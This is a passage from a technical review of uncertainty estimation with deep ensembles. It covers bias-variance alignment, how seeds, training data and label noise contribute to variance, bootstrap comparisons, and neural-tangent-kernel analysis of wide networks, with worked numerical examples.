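The leak looks much smaller in their test on real data, the durations of New York taxi trips. Members trained on about 12,000 records predicted an average noise variance of 0.1222 on a logarithmic scale, within 0.0004 of the estimate from an ensemble trained on all 1.2 million records. The discrepancy was larger where the predictions were less accurate, as the derivation implies. However, the comparison cannot reveal a bias that both ensembles share.

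### Bias-variance alignment in classifiers

Several experiments with image classifiers suggest that spread may track bias after all. In *On Bias-Variance Alignment in Deep Models*, Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) trained 20 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet photographs. Each copy had different starting weights and a different resample of the training set. For every test image, they computed the variance of the predicted probabilities and the squared bias, measured against the label itself, coded as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

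On correctly classified images, squared bias and variance were nearly equal. A linear fit between their logarithms explained 97.7% of the variation in the variance, and 97.9% to 99.6% for three other networks trained on smaller image datasets. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in BERT, a language model, after training it to classify questions. The pattern also held when the networks differed only in their seeds and the order of the data, as the members of a deep ensemble do. Chen and colleagues suggest using the variance to estimate the error on single unlabelled examples.

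The alignment depends on calibration. When a calibrated ensemble gives a class 70%, that class is correct 70% of the time. Suppose that, for one photograph, seven of ten members give "cat" a probability of 1 and the other three give "dog" a probability of 1. Summed over the two classes, the variance is 0.42, and the squared bias is 0.18 if the animal is a cat and 0.98 if it is a dog. If the ensemble is calibrated, 70% of the photographs with these predictions show cats, so the average squared bias is 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42, the same as the variance.

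The equality holds for the group of photographs as a whole, but not for each one. When the animal is a dog, the ensemble's answer is wrong and its squared bias is more than twice its variance. Chen and colleagues also report that squared bias exceeds variance on misclassified images. So a large spread is good evidence of a large error, but a small spread is weaker evidence of a small one.

Squared bias and variance align only if the members are also confident. If all ten members give "cat" a probability of 0.7, the variance is zero, while the average squared bias of a calibrated ensemble is still 0.42. Chen and colleagues prove that under calibration the gap between squared bias and variance equals the members' average uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the sum of their squared probabilities. The networks must also be large. The alignment disappeared in a very narrow eight-layer network.

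Another problem is that bias measured against the label includes label noise. If every photograph clearly shows one animal, the labels have no noise and the 0.42 is all bias. If the photographs are so blurred that people would call each one a cat 70% of the time, the ensemble's average prediction is exactly right, so its true bias is zero and the 0.42 is all noise. Photographs in standard datasets are mostly unambiguous, so in those experiments the variance probably tracks real bias on correctly classified images.

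The alignment is also specific to squared error. Chen and colleagues found that it broke down with the decomposition for log loss, and they explain why with a simple case. The true probability of "yes" is 0.5, half of the networks predict ε, and the other half predict 1 − ε. The central prediction is 0.5 for any ε, so the bias measured against the label is always 0.69 nats. The variance is zero at ε = 0.5, 1.61 nats at ε = 0.01, and grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

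Gruber and Buettner note that calibration error typically rises as the test data differ more from the training data. Alignment therefore gives the least assurance on unfamiliar inputs, where members may share their errors. It also does not extend to the sine curve, because nothing in regression ties the error of the average prediction to the spread of the members' predictions around it.

### Averaging probabilities can reduce bias

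For squared error, averaging networks lowers the variance and leaves the bias unchanged. For log loss, Gupta and colleagues show that averaging the members' log probabilities also leaves the bias unchanged, but averaging the probabilities themselves, as deep ensembles do, can raise or lower it. In the example with predictions of 0.6 and 0.8, where the true probability is 0.9, a large ensemble that averages probabilities predicts 0.70 instead of the central prediction of 0.71. This raises the bias from 0.107 to 0.116 nats.

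In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, averaging probabilities lowered the bias and gave a lower total loss than averaging log probabilities. The advantage came from a minority of the images. With five members on CIFAR-100, averaging log probabilities did better on almost 85% of the images, but only by about 0.05 nats, while averaging probabilities did better on the rest by about 0.42 nats. On these remaining images, some member tends to give the correct class a probability near zero, which lowers an average of logarithms far more than an average of probabilities. With two members and a noise-free label, averaging probabilities gives the lower loss exactly when the members' probabilities for the correct class add up to less than 1.

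Bias falls only if the members disagree, because the two kinds of average are the same when all members predict the same thing. Neither average removes an error that every member makes. Gupta and colleagues found that bias still dominated variance in their ensembles, and that bias fell faster with ensemble size when they mixed networks of different depths. The mixed ensembles had more variance but lower total loss.

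They caution that the networks in each of their estimates shared one training set, so any error due to the choice of training set counts as bias. In the invented regression example, averaging the seed-only estimates for sets A and B gives a squared bias of 10 and a variance of 1, while the true values are 9 and 2.

### Predicting the error directly

To account for the bias that spread leaves out, a user can train a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors, as Lahlou and colleagues do in DEUP. They collect the main predictor's losses on examples outside its training set and fit an error predictor to them. Subtracting an estimate of the noise from the predicted loss gives the excess risk. Without a noise estimate, the predicted loss is an upper bound on the excess risk. In the example with a mean that is wrong by 0.5, the error predictor should predict a loss near 0.26,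 and subtracting the noise of 0.01 leaves the squared bias of 0.25.

The noise estimate can't come from the main model's learned variance, which is also 0.26. Subtracting it would leave zero and hide the bias a second time. Repeated measurements at the same input would provide a separate estimate, but few datasets have them.

Lahlou and colleagues illustrate DEUP with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a variance with each prediction. They fitted it to points at the two ends of an interval, and its uncertainty band missed the true curve in the middle. After they added five points, the refitted model had almost no variance anywhere. DEUP used the errors of the original fit at new points to learn how far that fit's variance fell short, and gave more reasonable uncertainties in the gap. The ensemble spread can be an input to such an error predictor, along with an estimate of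 how densely the training data cover the region.

DEUP needs labelled examples that resemble the inputs people will use the model on. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) applies it to models that rank shares by expected return. The error predictor learns from a mixture of past market conditions, so it estimates the average risk under that mixture and cannot detect a change in conditions.

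## Random seeds, training data and label noise as sources of variance

A deep ensemble misses part of the variance as well as the bias, because its members have different seeds but the same training set.

### Seed variance and data variance

Let g_D be the average prediction at x over all seeds when the training set is D. An ensemble with infinitely many members would predict exactly this. One network's distance from the overall average ḡ then splits in two:

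g − ḡ = (g − g_D) + (g_D − ḡ)

For a fixed training set, g_D − ḡ is a fixed number and g − g_D averages to zero over seeds. Squaring and averaging therefore leaves no cross term:

E[(g − ḡ)²] = E[(g − g_D)²] + E[(g_D − ḡ)²]

The first term on the right is the seed variance, averaged over training sets, and the second is the data variance. Neal and colleagues use this split to separate the effect of optimization from that of sampling. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2023) calls the two parts procedural variability and data variability.

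In the invented regression example, the models trained on set A predict 11 and 13, and those trained on set B predict 13 and 15. The averages over seeds are 12 and 14, so the data variance is 1. The seed variance is also 1, and the two add up to the total variance of 2. Someone who has only set A can estimate the seed variance, and can make that estimate more precise by training more members on A, but cannot learn from those members that the average for B would be 14.

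In an extreme case, changing the seed has no effect on the predictions. Suppose a model predicts the same constant at every input and has 25 training labels whose noise has variance 1. Training on squared error moves the constant to the average of the labels, whatever its starting value, so the ensemble's spread is 0. But another 25 labels would have a different average, and the variance of such averages is 1/25, or 0.04. If the members also learn the noise variance, their estimate averages 0.96, because the labels lie closer to their own average than to the true mean. The ensemble's total uncertainty is then 0.96 on average, while the expected squared error on a fresh label is 1.04. Bagging would recover most of the missing variance, because averages of resampled sets of 25 labels have a variance of about 0.038.

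Seeds matter for neural networks because training can end at many different solutions, and very small changes decide which one. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) varied the starting weights, the order of the data and the random distortions of the training images one at a time. Varying any one of them produced as much variance as varying all three. In short training runs, a slight change to a single starting weight made two networks disagree on 7.0% to 7.5% of predictions, compared with about 8.5% for networks with different seeds.

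*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a small language model. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources contributed independently, the standard deviation with both varied would be about 0.0105. The comparison is rough because each estimate comes from only five runs. But varying either source alone also gave most of the benefit of ensembling.

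A training run this sensitive to its starting weights is presumably just as sensitive to a changed training example. Two networks trained from the same seed on different data would then differ by much more than the data variance implies, so the share of variance "due to data" depends on the definition. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) defines the variance over datasets with the seed held fixed. Suppose two seeds give predictions of 11 and 13 when trained on set A, and 15 and 13 when trained on set B. By the definition used here, the seed variance and the data variance are both 1. With the seed held fixed, the variance over datasets is 4 for the first seed and 0 for the second, and the average of 2 equals the total variance. The definition used here suits ensembles better because averaging the members removes everything it counts as seed variance.

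### Label noise counts twice

In the example with 25 labels, label noise with variance 1 produces an expected error of 1.04. Noise in the fresh test label contributes 1, which is aleatoric because no training set can reduce it. Noise in the training labels contributes the other 0.04, because the fitted constant contains their average noise. This part is epistemic and would fall to 0.01 with 100 training labels.

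When a prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights wᵢ that don't depend on the labels, independent label noise with variance σ² adds σ² Σ wᵢ² to the data variance. Averaging 25 labels gives each a weight of 1/25, so the noise adds σ²/25. A model that interpolates gives the label at a training input a weight of 1 there, so its variance at that input is σ². If all members use the same weights, label noise shifts their predictions equally and doesn't appear in the spread. The spread reflects label noise only to the extent that different seeds lead to different weights.

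An ensemble can show almost no uncertainty about a wrong label when its members interpolate it. Suppose someone has labelled a training photograph of a cat as "dog". Every member that fits this label gives "dog" a probability near 1, so the mutual information (epistemic uncertainty) and the average member entropy (aleatoric uncertainty) are both near zero, although a second annotator would probably reject the label. The wrong label may affect the members' predictions on similar photographs to different degrees, so the spread can be larger on those photographs than on the mislabelled one.

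Data variance comes from which points are sampled as well as from label noise. Two noise-free samples from the sine curve in the previous section would contain different points, so the curves fitted to them would differ.

### What averaging removes

For squared error, the spread has an exact meaning that needs no assumptions about how the members were trained. Let g₁, …, g_M be the members' predictions, ḡ_M their average and y any label. Then

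gᵢ − y = (gᵢ − ḡ_M) + (ḡ_M − y)

Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term is 2(ḡ_M − y) times the average of gᵢ − ḡ_M, which is zero. So

average member error − ensemble error = (1/M) Σ (gᵢ − ḡ_M)²

The right-hand side is the spread. Wood, Mu and colleagues credit this result to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023). *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves it for members with unequal weights as well.

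In the earlier regression example, the five members' predictions had a mean of 2.1 and a spread of 0.032. If the label is 3, the members' average squared error is 0.842 and the ensemble's is 0.81. If the label is 2.1, these errors are 0.032 and 0. The difference is 0.032 both times, although the ensemble is badly wrong in one case and exactly right in the other. The spread measures the error already removed by averaging the members' predictions.

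Wood and colleagues complain that people often wrongly cite this identity as the reason all ensembles work. The identity holds for squared error and a plain average. Their extension to other losses replaces the plain average with the members' central prediction, which for log loss means averaging log probabilities. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies the identity to yes-or-no forecasts and states that the gain equals the disagreement for any loss in this family, but with log loss and averaged probabilities the gain depends on the outcome. If two members give "yes" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, averaging the probabilities reduces the loss by 0.010 nats when the answer is yes and by 0.059 when it is no. Averaging the log probabilities reduces it by 0.025 in both cases.

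The identity compares the ensemble with its members. To find the ensemble's own error, we need the variance of its prediction. Huang and colleagues show that this is

data variance + (seed variance)/M

because independent seeds average out while the shared training set does not. Suppose that at some input the seed variance is 0.04, the data variance is 0.02 and the squared bias is 0.03. A single network has an expected reducible error of 0.09. An ensemble of ten has 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.004 = 0.054. Its spread, with the M − 1 correction, averages 0.04.

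The two numbers look close, but they have little in common. Of the 0.054, only 0.004 comes from the seeds, and the other 0.05 is bias and data variance that the spread does not include. (Without the M − 1 correction the spread averages 0.036, which is exactly the gap between 0.09 and 0.054.)

Huang and colleagues' experiments fit the formula well in some settings. They trained very wide networks on sums of sine functions with almost noise-free labels. With 16 inputs and 512 training points, the mean squared error was 0.00419 for one network and 0.00287 for an ensemble of two. Solving the formula from these two values gives a seed variance of 0.00264 and a remainder of 0.00155, which predicts an error of 0.00208 for five networks, close to the measured 0.00205. With fewer inputs, the agreement is often rougher and the errors vary a lot between repetitions.

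They also propose a way to remove the seed variance with less compute, which is to train a second network from the same starting weights as the first, on labels that are all zero. Away from the training points, the second network's predictions come from the random starting weights. In the theory of very wide networks, the first network's predictions contain the same contribution, so subtracting it gives the prediction of an infinitely large ensemble. In the setting with 16 inputs and 512 points, this gave an error of 0.00160, close to the remainder of 0.00155.

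### Comparing the spread with fresh training sets

Jiménez and colleagues argue that only simulation can measure the two parts of the variance separately. For the sine curve, they built a reference distribution by training 10 networks on each of 20 fresh datasets. With 100 training examples, its variance averaged 0.041 over the test inputs, compared with the ensemble's spread of 0.007. With 500 examples, the figures were 0.013 and 0.004.

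The paper attributes the gap to the missing data variance, but this probably explains only part of it. In the same experiment, the seed part of the reference distribution was larger than the data part at almost all test inputs. The seed part should therefore account for at least about half of the 0.041, or about 0.02, which is three times the spread. The training settings may explain the rest. The reference networks trained for 500 passes through the data, but the settings listed for the ensemble are 50, 250 and 500 passes, so the ensemble with 100 examples may have trained for less time, which would lower its variance.

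The taxi data allow a cleaner comparison. Jiménez and colleagues divided the trips into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each. The total variance was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from seeds and 0.0033 from the choice of subset. An ensemble trained on a single 1% sample had a spread of 0.0083, which is 64% of the total variance and 86% of the seed variance. The spread was below the total variance at most test inputs, but this gap mostly disappeared when they compared the spread with the seed variance alone.

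### The bootstrap comparison

Jain and Bates studied classification and reached a more favorable verdict on ensembles. Without fresh datasets, they simulated them with the bootstrap, which resamples the existing data. Each training example received a random weight, so it stayed in every set but counted more in some than in others. They trained a full ensemble on each reweighted dataset and split the overall mutual information into two parts. The seed part is the mutual information among networks trained on the same reweighted set, averaged over the sets. The resampling part is the mutual information among the seed-averaged predictions for the different sets.

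| Task | Members per ensemble | Resampling part ÷ seed part | Ensemble spread ÷ seed part | Rank correlation of spread and seed part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet photographs, reduced in size | 4 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions, 900 training images | 10 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News articles by topic | 10 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The ratios are slopes of lines fitted across the test inputs. The seed part was larger in every task, and an ordinary deep ensemble reproduced both its size and its ranking of the inputs. This is the evidence for their view that seeds account for most of the epistemic uncertainty.

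The two studies agree on more than their titles suggest. On the taxi data, the data variance is 0.34 times the seed variance, within Jain and Bates's range of 0.21 to 0.55. The spread is 54% to 78% of the sum of the seed and data parts across the four classification tasks, and 64% on the taxi data. In both studies, the spread tracks the seed part, which is usually the larger of the two. Jiménez and colleagues also count bias, which neither the bootstrap nor the reference variance includes. For ranking inputs, Jain and Bates have the better case, especially as Jiménez and colleagues found a strong correlation between the seed and data parts. For putting an error bar on a prediction, a shortfall of a quarter to a half matters, and bias can make it much larger.

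The bootstrap ratios have errors in both directions. Averaging predictions over a limited number of seeds leaves some seed variance, which counts as resampling variance. When disagreements are small, this inflates the ratio by about 1 divided by the number of members. Removing it would lower the four ratios to about 0.11, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.32, which would strengthen Jain and Bates's claim.

The bootstrap, however, reuses the same labels. Every example keeps some weight, so a network that interpolates fits the same wrong labels in every reweighted set, and the ensemble's spread leaves out the variance due to label noise. The reference distribution includes this variance because each new dataset has new labels. Jiménez and colleagues also tried a bootstrap ensemble on the sine curve, and with 100 examples its spread was 0.006, no better than the deep ensemble's 0.007.

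Jain and Bates prove that the bootstrap estimate converges to the Bayesian mutual information, which is obtained by updating a distribution over the parameters on the data. The proof assumes that the model is correct and that the data identify a single best set of parameters, which training finds almost exactly. Under those assumptions every seed ends in nearly the same place, as with the average of 25 labels, so the seed part is negligible. The theorem therefore supports the resampling part, which a deep ensemble lacks. The seed part dominates only in networks that break the assumptions, and Jain and Bates acknowledge that the assumptions can look tenuous for deep networks. The case for reading the ensemble's spread as most of the Bayesian quantity therefore rests on experiments, which compare the spread with the bootstrap estimate because the Bayesian value for a deep network is unknown.

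### More members or more data

Jain and Bates conclude that training a bigger ensemble may be a more effective way to reduce uncertainty than collecting more data. The formula for the ensemble's variance gives a rough test of when this holds. Doubling the ensemble from M to 2M members reduces the variance by (seed variance)/(2M). If the data variance is inversely proportional to the size of the training set, doubling the data halves it. Doubling the ensemble therefore reduces the variance more only when M is smaller than the seed variance divided by the data variance.

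The break-even point lies between about two and five members with the ratios that Jain and Bates report, and between about two and nine with the ratios corrected for the limited number of seeds. Treating mutual information as a variance is an approximation. Jain and Bates used ensembles of four or ten members, so they were already at or past this point in every task. In the example with a reducible error of 0.054, going from ten to twenty members reduces the error by 0.002, while doubling the data reduces it by 0.01 even if the bias stays the same.

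*Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2021), an early draft that has since been replaced, gives some support to the assumption about data variance. It estimated data variance and seed variance at one test point. The data variance fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples, while the seed variance barely changed. The data variance was more than four times the seed variance with two inputs and 200 examples, but the seed variance was about eight times the data variance with 32 inputs and 1,000 examples. Jiménez and colleagues found instead that both variances shrank with more data. If so, more data helps more than the break-even rule implies.

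In Jain and Bates's experiments, averaging ten networks raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0.83 to 0.89, but left it at 0.94 on news articles, and the score on skin lesions stayed at 0.81. They did not test the effect of more data, but their randomly reweighted datasets allow a comparison, because for estimating an average, a dataset with such weights is about as useful as one with half as many equally weighted examples. Single networks trained on the reweighted datasets scored 0.80 on CIFAR-10, 0.93 on the news articles and 0.79 on the skin lesions. By this crude measure, averaging helps more than doubling the data on CIFAR-10, and less on the other two.

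In 2023 experiments, Huang and colleagues compared enlarging the ensemble with doubling the training data. With eight inputs and 128 training points, one network had an error of 0.00407. Five networks reduced it to 0.00273, while a single network trained on 256 points reached 0.00213. Removing all the seed variance gave 0.00254, so even that helped less than doubling the data. At 512 points, enlarging the ensemble helped more. The error was 0.00136 for one network, 0.00074 for five, and 0.00085 for one network with twice the data. Enlarging the ensemble seems to be the right advice for someone who has plenty of data and only one or two networks.

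A user can't determine from the spread alone which situation applies, because that depends on the data variance. The spread estimates the variance of a single network, so adding members does not lower it. The direct remedy is a nested bootstrap, which trains a whole ensemble on each resampled dataset. With 50 resamples and five members per ensemble, this would require training 250 networks.

Huang and colleagues need as few as four networks. They split the data into two or more batches, train a network and its zero-label companion on each, and build a confidence interval from the differences between the corrected predictions. In their main experiments, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 95 to 99 of 100 repetitions. The coverage guarantee applies to large samples and very wide networks. The interval is for the prediction that training would reach with unlimited data, so it doesn't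 account for any bias that remains in that prediction.

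## What ensemble spread measures in very wide networks

Researchers have to train many copies of an ordinary network to estimate its seed variance. For a very wide network, they can calculate it from a formula, because such a network trains almost exactly like a linear model. The formula shows which parts of a seed's randomness still affect the network's predictions after training, and how the resulting variance differs from the uncertainty that Bayesian inference would give.

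### Wide networks train like linear models

In a network with thousands of units per layer, each weight needs to move only slightly to fit the training data. For small moves, the output at an input x is close to its linear approximation around the starting weights θ₀:

f(x, θ) ≈ f₀(x) + φ(x) · (θ − θ₀)

f₀ is the function the network computes before training, and φ(x) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights, evaluated at θ₀. In this approximation φ(x) stays fixed during training, so training amounts to linear regression with φ(x) as the features.

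The predictions depend on these features only through their inner products, Θ(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′). This function measures how much a training step that raises the output at x′ also raises it at x. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler named it the neural tangent kernel (NTK) in 2018.

Let X be the training inputs and Y their labels, and suppose that training minimises squared error in small steps until the network fits every label. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, write the trained member as

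f(x) = f₀(x) + Q(x)(Y − f₀(X)), with Q(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹

Q(x) is a list of weights, one for each training example. The prediction is the starting value at x plus a weighted sum of the errors that the starting function made on the training examples. At a training input, Q(x) gives that example a weight of 1 and the others 0, so the member reproduces the label. Rearranging separates the labels from the seed:

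f(x) = Q(x)Y + [f₀(x) − Q(x)f₀(X)]

The bracket is the part of the starting function that remains after training. A network trained on labels that are all zero predicts exactly this part, which is why Huang and colleagues could subtract such a network's predictions to remove the seed variance.

### The variance over seeds

As the layers grow without limit, Θ converges to the same function for every seed, so all members share the weights Q(x). The starting functions still differ. Their values at any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero and some covariance K(x, x′), which makes f₀ a Gaussian process. The mean prediction over seeds is Q(x)Y, and the variance is

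K(x, x) − 2Q(x)K(X, x) + Q(x)K(X, X)Q(x)ᵀ

K(x, x) is the variance of the untrained networks' outputs at x. The middle term is the part of that variance that training corrects, and it is large when the initial outputs at x and at the training inputs rise and fall together. The last term adds variance back because the correction depends on the random initial outputs at the training inputs.

Suppose there is one training input x₁ and one test input x. K is 1 at each input and 0.5 between them, and Θ is 2 at each input and 0.6 between them. Then Q(x) = 0.6/2 = 0.3, and the variance at x is 1 − 0.3 + 0.09 = 0.79. If the label at x₁ is 2, the members predict 0.6 on average at x.

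The variance does not depend on the labels, so the spread would be 0.79 for any label at x₁, clean or noisy. Since all members give the training labels the same weights, the spread leaves out all the variance due to label noise.

A Bayesian would treat the distribution of starting functions as a prior and keep only the functions that already pass through the training labels. Gradient descent instead bends every starting function until it passes through them. With the same prior, the Bayesian posterior variance is

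K(x, x) − K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹K(X, x)

In the example, the posterior variance is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. This is the lowest value the variance formula can give for any choice of weights, and it is reached when the weights are Q*(x) = K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹, here 0.5. Training uses 0.3 instead, which adds (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04. The seed variance of an infinitely wide network is therefore never below the posterior variance, and the two are equal if training changes only the last layer, since Θ then equals K.

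The ensemble's mean is also the posterior mean of a different Gaussian process, with covariance Θ. The posterior variance of that process at x is 2 − 0.6²/2 = 1.82, so the ensemble's variance differs from the posterior variance of both processes. A later section describes changes to training that give the ensemble the variance of a Bayesian posterior.

### Function noise and kernel noise

At finite width, Θ also depends on the seed. Kobayashi and colleagues separate this kernel noise from function noise, which is the randomness of f₀. They approximate the variance of a linearly trained member by a sum of five terms.

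| Term | Source | As the width h grows |
|---|---|---|
| Function noise | f₀, with the kernel averaged over seeds | tends to the infinite-width variance |
| Kernel noise | the kernel, with f₀ removed | falls as 1/h |
| Interaction | f₀ combined with the random part of the kernel | falls as 1/h |
| Covariance | correlation between the function-noise part and the rest | falls as 1/h |
| Remainder | everything else | falls as 1/h² |

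Kernel noise makes the spread depend on the labels again, because a member with f₀ removed predicts Q(x)Y, and Q(x) now varies with the seed. Doubling every label quadruples the variance of Q(x)Y, and noise in the labels can widen the spread.

In a toy problem, 300 networks with one hidden layer of 512 units learned to output 1 or −1 at points arranged in a star. The function-noise variance varied with the distance from an input to the points, while the kernel-noise variance varied with the angle between them. The interaction term depended on both. Kobayashi and colleagues also trained ensembles of 100 networks on 100 images at a time and found the predicted decay with width, even in networks deeper than their proof covers.

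These formulas assume linear training. For networks with one hidden layer, Kobayashi and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient descent changes the variance by at most the same order as the kernel-noise terms. The proof assumes the kernel changes by only about 1/h during training, which experiments support but no one has proved. So the function-noise term should carry over to real networks that are wide enough, but training may substantially change the kernel-noise terms.

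Kobayashi and colleagues test whether an ensemble detects unfamiliar inputs better without one of the two noises. To remove function noise, they subtract each network's output before training from its output after training. To remove kernel noise, they start all members from the same weights and give each one a different starting function by adding the output of a separate, untrained network. They score the ensembles by AUROC, the probability that the spread is larger on a random unfamiliar image than on a random familiar one. Guessing would score 0.5. The table gives their results for ensembles trained on 1,000 images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, or from CIFAR-10.

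| Ensemble | MNIST against clothing | MNIST against letters | CIFAR-10 against house numbers | CIFAR-10 against LSUN scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.971 | 0.924 | 0.516 | 0.789 |
| Function noise removed | 0.937 | 0.884 | 0.562 | 0.691 |
| Kernel noise removed | 0.978 | 0.922 | 0.509 | 0.758 |

Removing function noise, the only kind that remains at infinite width, made detection worse in three of the four comparisons. Removing kernel noise improved detection slightly in one, but it also cut the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 ensemble from 39.7% to 30.5%, probably because members that start from the same weights learn similar functions and gain little from averaging.

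The pattern was different for ensembles of eight WideResNets (larger image networks) trained on all of CIFAR-10. Kobayashi and colleagues report that removing function noise helped significantly on most of the unfamiliar datasets. But they use a lenient threshold of p < 0.2 to mark improvements, and with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data the AUROC rose only from 0.830 to 0.831. The gains seem to depend too much on the dataset to recommend removing either kind of noise as a rule.

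### An infinite ensemble as one larger model

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2025) studies a simpler model in which the hidden weights keep their random starting values and training changes only the output weights. Each hidden unit supplies one random feature of the input. With more features than training examples, many choices of output weights fit the labels exactly, and training finds the one with the smallest norm. The output weights start at zero, so there is no function noise, and members differ only in their random features.

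In this model, K(x, x′) is the average product of a random feature's values at x and x′. A single model with infinitely many features predicts Q*(x)Y. According to the main theorem of Dern and colleagues, an infinite ensemble of finite models makes the same prediction at every input if the number of features D exceeds the number of training examples N, the features do not have very heavy tails, and they can almost surely fit any labels.

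If the average member equals the infinitely wide model, the variance among members is the expected squared gap between a finite model and the infinitely wide one. Dern and colleagues conclude that ensemble spread measures how much predictions would change if the model had more capacity. Experiments with image classifiers, discussed in a later section, had already suggested a link between the spread and the gains from a larger network.

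The theorem appears too strong as stated. Suppose there is one training input with label 1. Each random feature is 1 or 2 with equal probability at that input, and always 1 at the test input. These features meet both conditions. A member whose two features are a and b at the training input predicts (a + b)/(a² + b²) at the test input. This is 1 if a and b are both 1, 0.6 if they differ, and 0.5 if both are 2, so the average over members is 0.675. But the infinitely wide model predicts 1.5/2.5 = 0.6.

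The error seems to lie in a proof step that multiplies the terms of a sum by different factors below 1 and assumes that the sum cannot grow. Positive and negative terms that cancelled before may no longer cancel.

This matters little for wide models. With 200 features instead of two, the average prediction in the example differs from the infinitely wide model's 0.6 by about 0.0005, while individual members have a standard deviation of about 0.011. Almost all of a member's expected squared gap to the infinitely wide model is therefore variance. In the simulations of Dern and colleagues, the average of 10,000 models with 200 features each was indistinguishable from the infinitely wide model, except when many training points were crowded together.

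### When the spread is a scaled Bayesian variance

The theorem does hold exactly if the features are Gaussian. A feature's value at a test input has a part that is a linear function of its values at the training inputs, plus a leftover that is uncorrelated with them. For Gaussian features, uncorrelated means independent, and the variance over members simplifies to

(posterior variance at x) × YᵀK(X, X)⁻¹Y / (D − N − 1)

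Only the posterior variance depends on x, so the spread ranks inputs exactly as a Gaussian process with covariance K would. The scale of the spread also depends on the number of features, which the user chooses. With six training examples, going from 200 to 400 features changes the denominator from 193 to 393 and roughly halves the spread, while the posterior variance stays the same.

ReLU units, the most common kind in neural networks, violate the Gaussian assumption. A ReLU feature is max(0, ω · x), where ω is a random vector of p weights, one per input dimension. If the feature is positive at p linearly independent training inputs, its values there determine ω, and therefore its value at every other input. The training values then determine the leftover completely, even though the two are uncorrelated.

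The spread then depends on x through both the posterior variance and a second factor. Dern and colleagues construct an example with one feature and one training input in which this factor is 1.39 at one test input and 0.78 at another. If the posterior variance were the same at both, the spread would still differ by a factor of 1.8. In their simulations with ReLU features, the spread and the posterior variance had clearly different shapes across the input range. ReLU features can also violate the condition that they fit any labels, since every feature may be zero at some training input, but this is unlikely with many features.

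Dern and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on 12,000 records of California house prices. An ensemble had about the same error as a single larger network with the same total number of parameters. But two large ensembles made more similar errors than two large single networks did, which their theory does not predict. They suspect large single networks are less stable to train, but did not investigate this.

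The equivalence also requires each member to start from the zero function. Ordinary networks start from random functions, so ensemble members still disagree somewhat at any width. An infinite ensemble of very wide networks matches one very wide network only after we subtract what remains of that single network's starting function.

### Spread shrinks as networks grow

If kernel noise falls with width, the measured spread should fall too. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Andreas Kirsch) tests this on MNIST with ensembles of ten networks. Their hidden layers had 64 and 32 units, multiplied by a width factor. Accuracy stayed between 98.0% and 98.7%.

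| Width factor | Mutual information on digits | Mutual information on clothing | AUROC, digits against clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| 8 | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.842 |
| 32 | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.847 |
| 128 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

The spread fell by three quarters on the familiar digits and by half on the unfamiliar clothing, so detection improved slightly. On clothing, the spread stopped falling at a width factor of about 32. This would fit the theory of wide networks, in which function noise remains after kernel noise disappears, although a classifier trained with log loss is outside the theory's assumptions. The paper instead cites NTK theory for the claim that infinitely wide networks converge to identical predictions whatever their seed. The variance formula implies this only if the starting functions are removed or negligible.

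Kirsch's own explanation is that a wide network is already an ensemble. Its layers average over many units, much as an ensemble averages over members, so an ensemble of wide networks resembles an ensemble of ensembles. Like Jain and Bates, Kirsch splits the mutual information into disagreement between groups of members and disagreement within them. As the groups grow, their averaged predictions converge, so the disagreement between groups tends to zero.

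This happened in a toy regression with four training points and ten groups of up to 64 networks. It also happened with random forests as the number of trees in each forest grew. A similar test divided 24 image classifiers into groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. Larger groups gave a lower spread and slightly worse detection of unfamiliar images. But the number of groups fell at the same time, and an estimate from two groups is much noisier than one from 24, so group size may not be what made detection worse.

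Kirsch looked for the hidden ensemble by extracting ten smaller networks from a single network with a width factor of 64. Each uses a subset of the rows and columns of the original weight matrices, chosen to have low training loss and to differ as much as possible from the others. The ten disagreed nearly as much as a full ensemble of the same width. However, on digits, that ensemble had only about a quarter of the spread of the narrowest networks. Because the search rewarded differences among the subsets, their disagreement partly reflects the strength of that reward.

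Ensemble members can be extracted from large pretrained image classifiers without a search. Many of these networks average their features over the regions of a photograph just before classifying it. Kirsch removed this step, obtained a separate prediction for each region, and treated the regions as members. For some networks, rejecting the photographs with the most disagreement between regions improved accuracy on the rest more than rejecting those with the highest entropy under the original network. Calibration was often worse. Regions may disagree because the object fills only part of the picture. Kirsch calls the results mixed but promising, and says they do not prove that implicit ensembling causes the shrinkage.

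### Too little spread with too little data

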